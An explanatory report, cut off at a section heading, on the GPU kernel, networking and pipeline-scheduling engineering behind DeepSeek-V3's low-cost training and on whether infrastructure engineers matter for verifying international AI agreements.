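# Low-level systems engineering as the scarce skill behind efficient AI training in small laboratories

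## What the engineers do and why it bears on treaties

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek note that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. V3 still scored close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time, on a range of standard tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the training run, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

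The infrastructure chapter takes up about ten of that report's roughly 35 pages of main text, compared with about one page on the training data. Most of the chapter explains how the chips exchanged data, in what order they worked and which number formats they used. If this kind of engineering is what lets a small company train a model near the frontier, then the people who can do it matter to any government that wants to limit or monitor such training.

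DeepSeek is the best-known lean laboratory, meaning an AI developer that reaches near-frontier models with far fewer staff or chips than the largest companies. DeepSeek and smaller developers such as the French company Mistral publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the lag between open-weight and closed models roughly indicates how near lean laboratories are to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, had been 130 days behind at its release. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the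 average lag since January 2026 at four months. These figures are only a proxy, because Amazon is not a lean laboratory and the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

### Inside a cluster

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. It consists mainly of processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, with fast memory beside them. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 SMs and the newer B200 has 148, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of a textbook written at Google DeepMind. NVIDIA made the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links to other GPUs, to comply with export rules. SMs do the arithmetic, but they can also move data, and an SM cannot compute while it is moving data.

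The programs that run on these units are called kernels, and each performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a data transfer. Most developers take theirs from standard libraries and never read the code. An engineer who finds that a library kernel wastes time can write a replacement, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, and occasionally in PTX, a low-level instruction language one step above the chip's machine code. The need for handwritten kernels comes and goes. According to *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the textbook that includes that chapter, Alex Krizhevsky had to write difficult CUDA code to make an early image-recognition network fast, but libraries made such work unnecessary within a couple of years.

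DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 GPUs in 256 servers, or nodes, of eight GPUs each. NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, linked the GPUs within a node, and InfiniBand, a fast network also common in scientific supercomputers, linked the nodes to one another. In practice, NVLink moved about 160 gigabytes a second and InfiniBand about 50. Data therefore travelled between nodes at roughly a third of the speed it travelled within them, and much of the engineering in DeepSeek's report addresses this difference.

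### One step of training

Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model layer by layer, and the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). A formula then scores how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. The optimiser then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the next batch begins.

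Zhao and colleagues timed this cycle for V3 on all 2,048 GPUs. One step took 19.9 seconds and covered about 63 million tokens, based on their daily total. Forward and backward work ran side by side for about 14 seconds, and one ran without the other for 3.6 seconds. The weight update took 0.3 seconds. GPUs spent the remaining two seconds waiting for work to reach them, a gap engineers call a pipeline bubble. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take about 235,000 steps of this size. An engineer who removes one second from each step therefore saves the whole cluster nearly three days.

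Training V3 on a single GPU would have taken 2.788 million hours, or about 318 years, and the model would not have fitted in the GPU's memory. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the company Hugging Face, gives the usual memory requirement as 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the model, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise master copy and 8 for the optimiser's running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. A model of V3's size needs about 10,700 gigabytes, or the full memory of 134 H100s. These figures exclude the activations, which are intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass.

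### Ways of dividing the work

So engineers split the job, and they can cut it along several lines at once.

With data parallelism, several groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. The groups average their gradients before each update so that the copies stay identical. Plain copying wastes memory, so DeepSeek used a refinement called ZeRO-1, in which each group keeps only a slice of the optimiser's stored values.

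Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. One set of GPUs holds the first layers, the next set holds the layers after those, and the batch moves through in small portions, as on an assembly line. V3's pipeline had 16 positions with 128 GPUs at each. The GPUs at the last position are idle until the first portion reaches them, and this kind of idle time is called a bubble.

The third cut comes from the model's design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture of experts (MoE) divides much of the model into sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In each of V3's MoE layers, a token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. As a result, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. Zhao and colleagues put training at about 250 billion operations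 per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. DeepSeek spread them over 64 GPUs in eight nodes, with four of the 256 experts on each GPU. In every MoE layer, tokens must then travel to their experts and back. Each GPU sends data to many others at once, which is called all-to-all communication. An MoE reduces computation but adds communication, much of it over the slower network between nodes.

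Tensor parallelism, another way to split the work, divides individual matrix multiplications among GPUs. It needs very fast links between them, and DeepSeek avoided it in training because of the H800's reduced NVLink speed.

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves in useful work, measures how well all this works. V3's cluster processed about 3.16 million tokens a second at 250 billion operations per token, which comes to 385 trillion operations a second for each of its 2,048 GPUs. The H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion, so utilisation was 39 percent. (A more generous way of counting the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, gives 44 percent.) V3 did most of its multiplications in an 8-bit format with twice that peak speed, so the 16-bit peak serves here more as a conventional baseline than as an upper limit.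 The remaining 60 percent or so includes the losses from waiting, data transfers and less efficient kernels.

### Two kinds of decision

An infrastructure engineer makes training run fast and reliably on a cluster. The engineer makes decisions about GPU code, networking, numerical formats and scheduling, such as which GPU holds which expert, how many SMs to set aside for communication, and which calculations can safely run in 8 bits. A research scientist chooses the architecture, data, objective and training method. Dividing V3's layers into 256 experts and training the model to predict more than one token ahead both count as research scientists' decisions.

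Soumith Chintala's note *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* (2024) summarises what people in large-scale training commonly know. It divides the work into three parts: fitting as large a network and batch as possible onto the GPUs, passing data between them as quickly as possible, and recovering from failures. Recovery matters because some component is often failing in a cluster of thousands of GPUs, and a single dead node can stop a run and force a restart.

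Austin and colleagues likewise address their textbook to two groups, researchers who design new architectures and engineers who make current models run fast. They also think new research now requires attention to efficiency at scale, which most researchers could ignore three or four years earlier. This report therefore defines researchers and engineers by the decisions they make, not by job title, so someone who designs an architecture and also rewrites its kernels is both. Some of the work at DeepSeek also combined the two roles. Zhao and colleagues credit the 8-bit training framework to collaboration between the company's "infrastructure and algorithm teams".

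### The argument about treaties

Utilisation matters to arms control because it affects how many chips a developer needs to train a given model. A developer that achieves half of V3's utilisation needs twice the chips or twice the time to train the same model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. V3's main training phase used 2,048 chips for a little under two months, which puts it at the very bottom of that range. Better engineering could bring a comparable run below the range, leaving fewer chips for inspectors to detect under a regime that counts them.

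People-based verification checks compliance through interviews, declarations of staff, tracking of employment, and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues, who call it personnel-based and include the work of intelligence agencies, base their case for it on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep a secret. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 name 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak against a violator who relies on a small team of vetted and closely watched people. Such a violator can leave out most of an ordinary laboratory's staff but has to include the people the project cannot run without. Inspectors who do not know which skills are indispensable, and who has them, may interview people the violator never needed.

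Infrastructure engineers are a candidate for that indispensable group. The argument that they are, and that a treaty should treat them so, has five premises:

1. Low-level engineering accounts for much of the low cost of training at lean laboratories.
2. Few people can do this engineering.
3. The skill stays in those people. It is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by doing, and neither published code nor software tools pass it on in full.
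4. Those people are a different group from the research scientists.
5. A verification regime can identify them and observe what they do.

Therefore a people-based regime must watch infrastructure engineers.

The first three premises together make the engineers a bottleneck. If the engineering saved little, a violator could do without it and buy more chips. If thousands of people could do the work, a violator could recruit someone unknown to inspectors. And if the skill were available in code or from an AI system, the violator would hardly need to recruit at all. The third premise is needed as well as the second because a skill can be rare among people and still be available to anyone who can download a library.

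Without the fourth premise, the conclusion might still be true, but it would add nothing to a regime that already monitors research scientists. The fifth turns a reason to monitor the engineers into a task inspectors could carry out.

Several of the premises are also matters of degree, and "much" in the first covers a wide range. If good engineering cut V3's chip requirement by a fifth, a violator without that engineering could make up the difference with about 500 more GPUs. If it cut the requirement tenfold, the violator would have to find and hide more than 18,000 extra GPUs.

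## How chips exchange data during training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that spreading V3's experts over several nodes made computation and communication take about equal time. A cluster that did them one after the other would have spent about half its time moving data. The first premise of the treaty argument depends partly on how much of that time engineers can save.

### A token's round trip

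Between layers, a token is represented by a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in V3. At each MoE layer, the GPU holding the token sends copies of the list to the GPUs that hold the token's eight experts, a transfer called the dispatch. Each expert puts its copy through three matrix multiplications and produces a new list of the same length. A second transfer, the combine, returns the results to the token's original GPU, which adds them up. The next layer needs that sum, so it cannot process the token until the last result has arrived. V3 makes both transfers in 58 of its 61 layers, and the backward pass repeats them with gradients.

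V3 sends each number to a node in 8 bits and returns it in 16, so a round trip moves about 21.5 kilobytes per token. A token sent to four nodes in each of the 58 layers, in both the forward and backward passes, accounts for about 10 megabytes of traffic. A training step has 63 million tokens, which comes to as much as 300 gigabytes for each of the 2,048 GPUs. InfiniBand carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the transfer takes about six seconds, compared with 19.9 seconds for the whole step. Sending a separate copy of each token to each of its eight experts would take up to twelve seconds.

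Engineers can reduce this delay by sending fewer bytes over the slow network or by sending them while the GPU computes. DeepSeek did both. Its DualPipe pipeline schedule runs computation on one portion of the batch during data transfers for another. This overlap helps only if the transfer code leaves most of the GPU free to compute, so DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for dispatch and combine.

### A route across two networks

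Zhao and colleagues explain that NVIDIA reduced the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Each node has eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, to compensate. In practice, NVLink carries 160 gigabytes a second in each direction and InfiniBand carries 50, so NVLink is still 3.2 times as fast. DeepSeek designed its data routing around that ratio.

Finn's *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* uses a small example cluster of eight GPUs in two nodes, with two experts on each GPU, where each token goes to two experts. If a token starts on the first GPU of node A and its experts are on the third and fourth GPUs of node B, the obvious method sends two copies over InfiniBand, one to each expert. V3's kernels would send one copy to the first GPU of node B, which would pass it on over NVLink to the third and fourth.

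The largest saving comes from sending only one copy of a token to each node. If the token's eight experts are on four nodes instead of eight, InfiniBand carries four copies instead of eight, and NVLink passes the token between GPUs within each node.

Eight experts picked at random from V3's eight nodes would be spread over about 5.3 nodes on average, and sometimes over all eight. DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to four nodes per token. For each node, the router adds up the token's two highest scores among the 32 experts there. It keeps the four nodes with the highest totals and picks the eight experts from those. If a token's best experts are spread over more than four nodes, some of the experts it is sent to will be slightly worse matches. DeepSeek checked on smaller models that this did little harm before using it in the full run. Deciding which experts a token may use is normally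 a research scientist's job, but DeepSeek added this restriction because of the speed of the cables between nodes.

The copy always goes to the GPU with the same index in the target node, for example from third GPU to third GPU, because each GPU and its InfiniBand card belong to one of eight separate networks. The third GPU of one node therefore has a direct path only to the third GPUs of other nodes. Data for any other GPU has to cross between networks inside a node, over NVLink or the slower PCIe connection. When the copy is sent to the same index, it crosses in the receiving node, where it has to travel over NVLink anyway.

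The receiving GPU forwards each token as soon as it arrives. Sending a copy to each of two experts over NVLink takes about 0.63 times as long as the InfiniBand transfer that delivered the token, so the dispatch would take about 60 percent longer if the kernel finished all the InfiniBand transfers before it started forwarding. When the two overlap, NVLink has spare capacity. DeepSeek calculates that a token could use up to 13 experts on four nodes, instead of eight, in the same communication time.

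The combine follows the route in reverse. Results from experts in the same node go to one GPU, which adds them and sends a single list of numbers back over InfiniBand. Without this step, each expert's result would cross the slow network separately, at 16 bits per number.

### Twenty SMs out of 132

On the H800, the SMs do this forwarding and adding. They also copy data in and out of the network buffers, convert number formats and arrange incoming tokens by expert. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the GPU's 132 SMs, or 15 percent, for these tasks. The tensor cores in those SMs, the circuits that do fast matrix multiplication, sit idle meanwhile. Less efficient kernels would have needed more SMs to use the full bandwidth of both networks, leaving fewer for computation.

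The kernels divide the 20 SMs into ten channels. Threads on an SM run in groups of 32 called warps, and DeepSeek gave different warps different jobs. During dispatch, some warps send tokens over InfiniBand, some forward arriving tokens from InfiniBand to NVLink, and some receive tokens from NVLink. The combine step has three matching jobs in the opposite direction. If the same threads did all three jobs in turn, one network would sit idle while they used the other.

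The kernel also moves warps from one job to another as the load changes. Routing differs from batch to batch, so with a fixed allocation some warps would run out of work while others fell behind.

The communicating SMs can slow down the other 112 as well. All SMs share the L2 cache, a fast store between them and the GPU's main memory. Tokens in transit pass through it only once, but they can push out data that the computing SMs will soon need again and then have to fetch from main memory. DeepSeek used custom PTX instructions to keep the transfers from filling the cache, and tuned the size of the chunks it sent. Large chunks take up more of the cache, while small ones require more messages, each of which adds overhead.

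DeepSeek used these PTX instructions within CUDA, so the popular claim that it "bypassed CUDA" is wrong. PTX is part of CUDA. NVIDIA's compiler turns CUDA code into PTX on the way to machine code, and programmers can write individual PTX instructions inside a CUDA program to control a particular operation. DeepSeek did this for some of its memory operations, overriding the compiler's choice of instructions in a few places where the choice mattered. Ecosyste.ms' *DeepEP* (2025), an index entry for DeepSeek's communication library, published in February 2025, lists the library's language as CUDA. DeepSeek's *DeepEP* also has a build option that turns off its most aggressive PTX instructions. Because PTX works only on NVIDIA chips, using it tied the code more closely to NVIDIA.

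### Losses that remained

Later work has found a good deal of time that these kernels still lose.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Spatial and Temporal RailWave*, tested DeepEP on 32 H800s and on 32 H20s, another NVIDIA chip. They used routing records from real training of GLM-4.5-Air, an MoE model with 106 billion parameters, and found two problems. The first comes from the same-index rule. A GPU with many tokens to send must send them all through its own card, even if the card next to it is idle. In one H20 test, the four card positions carried 54, 24, 15 and 7 percent of the traffic. Balancing the load among experts, which MoE developers already do, hardly helps, because differences in expert load explained only 2 percent of the variation in imbalance among the sending cards.

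The second problem is that several nodes may send to the same node at once and overload it. A worse sending order raised the total delay from 1.8 to 3.0 seconds for the same data.

Wang and colleagues spread the traffic over all the cards and sent it in rounds, with each node receiving from only one other node at a time. This made communication on the H800s 2.0 to 5.8 times faster. The researchers measured only the transfers, using sending patterns they had constructed, and left out planning time on the CPU. Training as a whole would speed up by much less, because in a well-scheduled run much of the transfer already happens during computation.

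Setting aside a fixed number of SMs is also wasteful, because the amount of data to move rises and falls within a single layer, so any fixed split leaves some of them idle at some point. *KOSMOS* (Magro, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AMD's GPUs, whose compute units correspond roughly to SMs. Its kernels let each unit switch between moving data and computing, depending on what is ready. Reduced versions of DeepSeek-V3 and another large MoE model trained 1.29 to 1.83 times faster with these kernels than with DeepEP. However, DeepSeek wrote DeepEP for NVIDIA hardware, so it may be a weak baseline on AMD's.

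Their measurements also suggest that reserving SMs slows computation less than the number reserved implies. AMD's chips run at their power limit, so when some units stop multiplying matrices, the others can run faster. With an eighth of the units taken away, matrix multiplication kept 93 percent of its speed on average. If the H800 behaves similarly, reserving 20 SMs for V3's training reduced the chip's computing speed by less than 15 percent.

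### One kernel for a whole layer

In 2026 DeepSeek released V4, whose larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the limit on how many nodes a token may visit and redesigned how it divides the model among GPUs to keep training efficient. It also replaced the separate communication and computation kernels with a single kernel, MegaMoE.

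An MoE layer has four stages: dispatch, a first round of matrix multiplication, a second round, and combine. When these run as separate kernels, experts whose tokens have already arrived may have to wait for the rest of the dispatch. MegaMoE splits the experts into small groups, or waves, and each wave starts computing as soon as all its tokens have arrived. Meanwhile, the network brings in tokens for the next wave and sends out results from the previous one. Once this pipeline is running, the network and the tensor cores both stay busy.

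DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times over strong baselines without this fusion for general inference, which means running a finished model. The speedup reached 1.96 times where delay matters most, such as in reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Some reinforcement learning batches are very small, and waves help keep the hardware busy. None of these figures measures pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text. A team at Stanford University and Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, notes in a paper on a rival design that the published kernel has no backward pass.

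DeepSeek also worked out how fast a network has to be for communication to disappear behind computation. Let C be the number of operations a GPU can do per second, and B the number of bytes its link can carry per second. A job with V_comp operations and V_comm bytes takes V_comp/C seconds to compute and V_comm/B seconds to transfer. The transfer can be hidden completely if it takes no longer than the computation:

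V_comm/B ≤ V_comp/C, or equivalently C/B ≤ V_comp/V_comm

Now take one token's visit to one expert. The token is a list of h numbers. The expert has three matrices, each with h × d entries, where d is the expert's internal width. Each entry requires one multiplication and one addition, so the visit takes 6hd operations. The token travels out at one byte per number and back at two, which makes 3h bytes. Therefore:

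C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d

The length of the list cancels out, so the limit depends only on the expert's width, d. In V4-Pro d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can therefore keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) of computation. A link of 50 gigabytes per second, like V3's InfiniBand, can keep up with about 307 TFLOP/s, and one of 160, like its NVLink, with about 983. The H800's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is about 1,980 TFLOP/s. V4-Pro's experts running at that speed would need more bandwidth than either link provides, although no real kernel runs at peak all the time.

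V3's experts are narrower, with d at 2,048. By the same formula, InfiniBand could keep up with only about 205 TFLOP/s per GPU if each token crossed it separately for each of its eight experts. V3 instead sends one copy of the token per node, to at most four nodes, which cuts the eight crossings to four or fewer and raises the limit to at least 410 TFLOP/s. V3's GPUs averaged 385 TFLOP/s over a whole training step. That average includes attention and idle time, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that InfiniBand would have slowed the GPUs without this routing.

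The condition assumes evenly spread traffic and a link that is always full, and Wang and colleagues found neither on real clusters. DeepSeek concludes that bandwidth beyond the threshold brings little, and that chip makers should aim for the balance point instead. It also reports that a kernel that keeps computation, memory and network busy at the same time can hit the chip's power limit, which then slows everything down.

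### Kernels for a rack of 72 GPUs

V3's two-stage route made sense because only eight GPUs shared a fast connection. NVIDIA's newer NVL72 systems link 72 GPUs over NVLink at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, and any GPU in the rack can reach any other in one hop. An entire group of experts can fit inside the rack, which removes much of the reason for the two-stage route. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier MoE systems, written for the previous generation of hardware, performed badly on the NVL72. In nearly half of the tests, a plain baseline built from standard libraries beat all the specialised systems tested, including ones based on DeepEP.

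Like MegaMoE, Mixture-of-Kittens puts a mixture-of-experts layer into one kernel, but it also handles the backward pass. Some of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors move data while the others compute, and engineers can adjust the split for each model.

In older systems, the sending GPU usually pushes tokens to the receiver and must then signal that they have arrived. With 64 GPUs, those signals took up 18 percent of the dispatch time. In Mixture-of-Kittens, the receiving GPU fetches its own tokens and can detect when they arrive, which removes almost all of the signalling time. The GPU that computes the results still pushes them back, because it can detect when they are ready.

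The second choice is how many tokens to handle at a time. Small portions leave the tensor cores short of work, while large ones mean a long wait for the first portion to arrive and the last to return. The best size ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens depending on the model and the load, and for a given workload it was 1.4 to 3.5 times as fast as the worst. Sul and colleagues therefore left the size adjustable.

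The third choice is to exchange tokens without waiting for the CPU. The number of tokens an expert will receive is unknown until the router has run, so many systems pause to send the count to the CPU, which then reserves memory. The CPUs in NVL72 racks ran common operations 1.5 to 3 times more slowly than those in a conventional server, so these pauses waste a lot of time. Mixture-of-Kittens instead passes tokens through a fixed block of GPU memory, which it reuses from the start each time it reaches the end. This is 1.7 percent slower on average than reserving enough memory for every token.

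Sul and colleagues timed single MoE layers with the dimensions of four open-weight models, on groups of 64 GPUs with 2,048 tokens each. The table shows the speedups in 8-bit arithmetic over the fastest public alternative. The last column gives the speedup in total forward and backward time.

| Layer dimensions from | Forward | Backward | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.37× | 1.78× | 2.05× |
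| GLM-5.2 | 2.16× | 1.39× | 1.70× |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1.99× | 1.29× | 1.56× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.84× | 1.22× | 1.46× |

The headline figure of 2.37 is the best result for the forward pass. Cursor also tested the system in the software it uses to train Composer, its coding model. On 512 GPUs, throughput rose by a factor of 1.41, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, so they did work that would previously have taken about 720 GPUs.

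The second number is smaller for several reasons. Training includes the backward pass, which has about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so communication takes a smaller share of the time and there is less to gain. A training step also includes work outside the MoE layers, such as attention, that the new kernel does not speed up. Earlier studies cited by Sul and colleagues put the MoE share of large-scale training at more than half. If it were 60 percent and those layers became twice as fast, the step would take 70 percent as long, and throughput would rise by a factor of 1.43. The second number also comes from a different comparison, against Cursor's previous software, which was already well tuned and ran DeepEP's transfers alongside the company's own 8-bit kernels.

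The speedup is also larger when each GPU processes fewer tokens. In the single-layer tests on 64 GPUs, forward speedups were between 2.56 and 2.74 with 1,024 tokens per GPU, but only between 1.46 and 1.63 with 4,096, because more computation was available to cover the transfer time. Cursor's real training runs use more GPUs and fewer tokens on each than the 512-GPU test did, so Sul and colleagues expect a speedup of more than 1.41 there. They also expect larger gains on future hardware. NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, multiplies 8-bit computing speed by 3.5 but NVLink bandwidth by only 1.67, so keeping the chips busy will require about twice as much computation per byte transferred as it does now.

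## Pipeline scheduling and idle time

V3's GPUs were idle for about two seconds of every training step. This idle time depends partly on the order in which each GPU processes its portions of the batch. DeepSeek designed DualPipe to reduce idle time and hide data transfers.

### Where the bubble comes from

Engineers call each position in the pipeline a stage and each portion of the batch a micro-batch. The timetable below has four of each. Each stage takes one unit of time for a forward pass and two for a backward pass, which requires about twice as much arithmetic. F2 is the forward pass of micro-batch 2, B2 is its backward pass, and a dot marks an idle slot.

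```
Time      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20 21
Stage 1  F1 F2 F3 F4  .  .  .  .  .  . B1 B1  . B2 B2  . B3 B3  . B4 B4
Stage 2   . F1 F2 F3  .  .  .  . B1 B1 F4 B2 B2  . B3 B3  . B4 B4  .  .
Stage 3   .  . F1 F2  .  . B1 B1 F3 B2 B2 F4 B3 B3  . B4 B4  .  .  .  .
Stage 4   .  .  . F1 B1 B1 F2 B2 B2 F3 B3 B3 F4 B4 B4  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Stage 4 cannot start until micro-batch 1 has passed through the other three stages. Stage 1 finishes its forward passes at time 4, then idles until the first gradient arrives six time units later. Every stage works for 12 of the 21 units and idles for nine.

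This order is the one-forward-one-backward schedule, or 1F1B. After a few forward passes to fill the pipeline, each stage alternates between forward and backward passes. The older GPipe schedule runs all the forward passes first. According to *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022), the two are equally fast, but 1F1B needs less memory because each micro-batch finishes sooner, so the GPU can discard that micro-batch's saved activations earlier. Stage 4 in the timetable never holds more than one micro-batch's activations, while under GPipe it would hold four.

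With P stages, 1F1B leaves each stage idle for (P − 1)(F + B) units, where F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass. This idle time does not depend on the number of micro-batches, so with 32 micro-batches instead of four, each stage would work for 96 units and still idle for nine. But the batch size is fixed, so using more micro-batches makes each one smaller. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software, warns that small micro-batches make the matrix multiplications less efficient.

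### Splitting the backward pass

At each layer, the backward pass computes two gradients. The preceding stage needs the gradient for the layer's inputs before it can begin its own backward pass, but no other stage needs the gradient for the layer's weights. Training software normally computes the two together, so the preceding stage has to wait for both.

Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, separated the input-gradient and weight-gradient calculations. In their schedules, each stage calculates the input gradient, sends it on at once, and leaves the weight gradient until it would otherwise be idle. If the weight gradient takes W units of time, the idle time falls to (P − 1)(F + B − 2W). Sending gradients to each stage earlier saves one W, and filling gaps at the end with postponed weight calculations saves the other. In the timetable above, with W = 1, idle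 time would fall from nine units to three.

The team at Sea AI Lab, the research group of the Singaporean internet company Sea, could remove nearly all of the remaining bubble by roughly doubling the memory for activations. Training also normally pauses at the end of each step, while all stages check the overall size of the gradient before any of them updates its weights. In the team's scheme, each stage updates on partial information and undoes the update in the rare case that the full check fails.

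A program computed the order of operations from measured timings. On up to 32 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, throughput was up to 23 percent higher than 1F1B's with similar memory use, and up to 31 percent higher when it used more memory. Qi and colleagues also found that the training loss after every step was bit-for-bit identical to 1F1B's. Another group used the same split in *2BP* (2024).

### Pairing forward and backward work

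DualPipe builds on the split backward pass, but its main purpose is to hide the all-to-all transfers. A chunk is one micro-batch's forward or backward pass through one stage. A forward chunk cannot compute anything during its dispatch and combine, so DualPipe runs it alongside a backward chunk from a different micro-batch. Neither chunk needs the other's results, so the GPU can compute for one while transferring data for the other. DeepSeek's engineers set by hand how many SMs handled computation and how many handled communication.

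Two forward chunks would also be independent of each other, but NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) finds that pairing them doubles peak activation memory and leaves less computation to overlap with the transfers.

For the pairing to work, each GPU needs a forward chunk and an unrelated backward chunk ready at the same time. DualPipe supplies them by sending half the micro-batches from the first GPU in the pipeline to the last, and the other half in the opposite direction. The first GPU therefore must hold the model's first layers for one direction and its last layers for the other.

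DeepSeek-V3's two-directional schedule requires two copies of the parameters. Earlier two-directional schedules also did, including Chimera and *BitPipe* (2024), which appeared two months before V3. DeepSeek considered the extra memory acceptable because expert parallelism already left each GPU with a small part of the model. If V3's 671 billion parameters were spread evenly over 16 pipeline stages of 64 GPUs each, each GPU would hold about 0.66 billion. A second copy at 2 bytes per parameter would take about 1.3 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes, plus space for gradients.

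### The size of the bubble

The notes to DeepSeek's published *DualPipe* code (2025) compare the idle time of three schedules. F&B is the time for a paired forward and backward chunk. The worked column assumes 16 stages, as in V3, with F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3, so that pairing does not change the computation time.

| Schedule | Idle time | With 16 stages | Copies of parameters | Peak activations, in micro-batches |
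|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (P − 1)(F + B) | 15 × 3 = 45 | 1 | 16 |
| Zero-bubble (ZB1P) | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 × 1 = 15 | 1 | 16 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 7 × 2 = 14 | 2 | 17 |

DualPipe saves 31 units of idle time compared with 1F1B, but only one compared with the zero-bubble schedule, which was already public. That one unit is about half a percent of the 192 units of computation each GPU performs in a step with 64 micro-batches. It would also be easy to lose, because DualPipe's bubble would grow to 15.4 units if pairing stretched F&B from 3 to 3.2.

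These figures leave out transfers, which DeepSeek estimated took as long as computation for V3. If that time is split equally between the forward and backward passes, F becomes 2.5 and B becomes 3.5 without overlap, while a perfectly overlapped pair still takes 3. For 64 micro-batches, the zero-bubble schedule then takes 384 units plus a bubble of 60, and DualPipe takes 192 plus a bubble of 24.5. DualPipe would finish in about half the time, almost entirely because it overlaps communication with computation.

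In practice, overlap is less complete because computation and transfers compete for the same chip. Tao and colleagues ran token transfers alongside the experts' matrix multiplications on 16 GPUs, using their own transfer code. The multiplications slowed by 23 to 27 percent. With enough of the GPU assigned to the transfers, running both jobs together still took 22 to 25 percent less time than running them one after the other. Without any slowdown from overlap, the saving would have been about 40 percent.

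### Cut in half

DeepSeek published the DualPipe code on 26 or 27 February 2025. *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a post dated 27 February, showed that the schedule did not need its second direction. The same four researchers had written the zero-bubble paper.

Researchers noticed that a DualPipe schedule consists of two mirrored halves. With eight GPUs, the first and eighth hold the same layers and do the same work at the same times, as do the second and seventh, and so on. The researchers removed the last four GPUs and reconnected the rest so that each micro-batch follows a V-shaped path, from the first GPU to the fourth and then back to the first, where it passes through the model's last layers.

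At this point each GPU still holds as many parameters as before, because half as many GPUs share the model. The second step divides the model into twice as many stages, each with half the layers, and spreads them over all eight GPUs. Each GPU then holds half as many parameters as under DualPipe, with no duplicate copy.

The cut-in-half schedule's idle time on P GPUs is ((P − 1)/2)(F&B + B − 3W). With 16 GPUs and the same timings as above, this is 15 units, one more than DualPipe and the same as the zero-bubble schedule. Data also crosses between stages twice as often, but Qi and colleagues consider this minor compared with the traffic between experts. They add that there is no reason to tie forward and backward chunks together in a model without expert parallelism. Untying them produces a schedule from their 2024 paper that in theory has no bubble.

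DeepSeek added the change to its code as DualPipeV. Outsiders had understood a laboratory's schedule from public material and improved it within a day or two, which counts against the idea that this part of the skill stays inside the laboratory. But these outsiders were specialists, and DualPipe already used their split backward pass, so their speed is little guide to how long a capable engineer from another field would need.

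Other teams reached the same goal in different ways. NVIDIA's software pairs forward and backward passes within an ordinary 1F1B pipeline in which each GPU holds several separate groups of layers. It runs one extra micro-batch before the alternating phase begins, so that neighbouring passes do not depend on each other. Huawei developed its own version for its Ascend chips, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports hiding 95 percent of communication.

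### From timetable to running code

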